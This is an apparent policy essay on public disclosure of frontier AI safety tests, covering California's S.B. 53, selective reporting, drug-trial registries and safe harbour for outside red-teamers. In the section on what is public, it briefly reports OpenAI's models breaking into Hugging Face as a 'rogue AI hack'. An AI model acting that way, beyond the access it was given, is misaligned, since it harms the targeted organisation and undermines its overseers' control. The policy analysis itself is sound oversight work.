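| Access to the model | Researchers try their own attacks | They may find dangers the evaluator missed | Someone may steal or misuse the model |

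Announcing that a test took place does little harm, so a law could always require it. Raw data is much riskier to publish. For example, the data from one test might show that two of four failures came from a broken server, but it would also give criminals six working attacks. The evaluator could instead show the data to a few vetted reviewers.

When a test method is public, companies can design their products around it, as car makers have done. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began testing how cars performed when the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. The public test had made cars safer, but mostly on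 the side that manufacturers knew the institute would check. Hidden questions, such as those in AILuminate, reduce this problem for AI tests.

### What is public now

California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer can comply by including these summaries in a system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. New York and Illinois have similar requirements that are not yet in force.

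The law therefore requires disclosure that a test took place and a summary of the result, but not the full method or the raw data. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google responded to a similar California law on training data with short, vague statements.

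Some of the most important information stays confidential. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, with the data combined and anonymized. Some serious incidents will never reach the office, because a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

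Under the EU's AI Act, comparable disclosures go to regulators instead of the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Regulators may learn more this way, but outsiders cannot judge how regulators use the information.

Government testers mostly decide for themselves which results to release. UK AISI named Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in its December warning about monitoring. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and easier to hijack than American ones. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the models, which is an innocent reason to publish more about them. But an agency that published detailed criticism only of foreign models would help American developers even if every report were accurate.

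### Missing tests and quiet changes

Outsiders can notice a missing test only if they read the reports. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but it published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without safety tests. OpenAI may have run tests without publishing the results. The writers believed the same thing had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro, and were embarrassed that nobody seemed to have pointed it out.

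Developers also have some freedom to decide when a model is new. S.B. 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, but lets each large developer describe how it decides which modifications are substantial. In early 2026 an updated version of Google's Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. A law could leave less to the developer's judgement by requiring a new report whenever a model's score on a standard test rises by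 a set amount.

Developers' promises about testing change too. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Where developers had published explanations of their revisions, the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes and left out 30% altogether. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. The explanations were more likely to miss a weakened commitment (70%) than a strengthened one (52%).

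Language models did much of the classification, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But two other models also classified most changes in a sample as weakening a commitment. California requires developers to justify a major change to a framework within 30 days, but not to list what they changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, though not of the largest.

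### Comparing one report with another

Buyers can compare models only if developers run similar tests and describe them properly. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked for 23 pieces of information that a reader needs to judge a test of chemical or biological danger, using *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard that McCaslin and Righetti helped write. For 16 of the 23, at least one report provided part of the information. No report provided the other seven, which included an example question and full details of how the testers prompted the model. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so others were probably worse.

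All three reports included a version of the same virology test. OpenAI used one in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could therefore have missed a real increase in ability. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published, so OpenAI's choice of version is not evidence of bad faith.

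Google's report gave margins of error for this test but no scores for human experts, while the other two reports gave expert scores but no margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the rest. Google had compared it only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look less significant.

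Evaluation results are still difficult to compare across developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a November study of what developers disclose about monitoring models' written reasoning, found that Anthropic defines several measures differently from its competitors. A common reporting form would help, although developers might do no more than it required. Reports can also be selective. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the card understated how serious the declines in safety were, and found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

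Openness also varies greatly between companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on matters including training data, risk reduction and monitoring, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). The index had new criteria and included some companies for the first time, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall. Products built on the models often have even less documentation. Developers had published safety evaluations for only four of 13 highly autonomous AI agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

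A report can be complete even if the test it describes was easy to pass. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat thorough documentation as proof of thorough testing.

Entrants can learn from current reports which dangers to look for and which public tests to use. They learn much less about how incumbents prompted their models, which they would need to repeat the work. If a full description halved the $4 million cost of building a test in the earlier example, publication would save an entrant $2 million.

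Rival developers have the skill and the motive to challenge a decision to pass a model too leniently, but to do so they need the test method and often the raw data. With only about five frontier developers, each might overlook the others' weak tests to avoid scrutiny of its own. An incumbent might also use objections to delay a new entrant. To limit such delays, the regulator could accept only objections that identify a specific error, and let the release go ahead while it checks them unless the danger appears urgent.

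### What drug-trial registries achieved

When companies choose which results to publish, the public record can look better than the full evidence, as it did for antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, while the agency's figure was 51%.

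Clinical trial registries require researchers to state in advance what they will measure, so they cannot pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Treatments showed a significant benefit in 57% of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration was rare, but in 8% of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain some of the difference.

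Registration works less well without enforcement. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

AI developers could register their main tests in advance, along with the scores they would consider dangerous. Reed and colleagues found no report that specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Developers run too many informal tests to register them all, so any requirement to register should cover only tests that support a decision to release a model. The regulator could keep the test questions secret and publish the rest of each registration.

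### Who decides what stays secret

S.B. 53 lets the developer decide what to remove from the documents it publishes in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law does not require anyone to check whether the removal was justified.

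*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an outside evaluator who has seen the full text could state whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. This is practical only if the developer does not control the evaluator's report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, so at least the largest developers can accept these terms.

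Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared confidentially with the developer, and classified details of a model's capabilities. For a model that can attack power stations, the public might see a poor cybersecurity rating, the developer would learn which safeguards failed, and only people with security clearance would see how the attack worked.

The tiers would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models without learning the details of the government's concern. But they could also hide favouritism. Suppose two models can carry out the same attack, and officials give the first a poor rating but classify everything about the second. The public would think only the first was dangerous, and rivals would have no published pass to contest.

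Officials should publish a rating for every model on the same scale, even when the evidence is secret. They could also publish how many findings about each developer they had classified. An inspector or judge with security clearance could then investigate any unusual number, which might reflect favouritism or simply a more dangerous model. The inspector should be able to compare the secret findings on different companies' models and make officials release anything that no longer needs to be secret.

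### Trust but verify

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing S.B. 1047. Ziosi and colleagues explain the approach in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then verify their claims. This lets the state gather evidence for future laws without fixing today's testing methods in a statute.

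California relies on AI developers' claims much more than it verifies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that S.B. 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues support the law but agree that California needs stronger independent assessment and enough information about serious incidents. Job moves in their own field show how difficult independence is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI.

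*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes California's S.B. 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved independent verification organisations. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. In September 2026, Governor Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification and on placing auditors inside companies. If neither becomes compulsory, developers that want to hide problems can decline to be verified.

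### Protection for outside testers

Once a model is on sale, researchers can test it without the developer's cooperation, but they take a legal risk. If the terms of use forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, the developer can close the account of a researcher who tries, or sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not bind companies, and it was written for ordinary computer security, so it may not cover a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon.

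In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The California report also recommended a safe harbour for outside evaluators, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. S.B. 53 protects employees who report dangers but has no equivalent protection for outside researchers.

A safe harbour needs conditions, because a criminal could also claim to be doing research. The law could require researchers to avoid customers' data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. An independent body should decide who qualifies, because developers could admit friendly researchers and exclude critics.

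The restrictions on Fable in June followed a report of a flaw by researchers at Amazon, a company too large for Anthropic to easily ignore. A university student who found the same flaw would have had much less protection. If one reported flaw can take a model off the market, developers have a strong reason to discourage such research. A published standard for how serious a flaw must be before the government acts would make developers less afraid of what outsiders might find.
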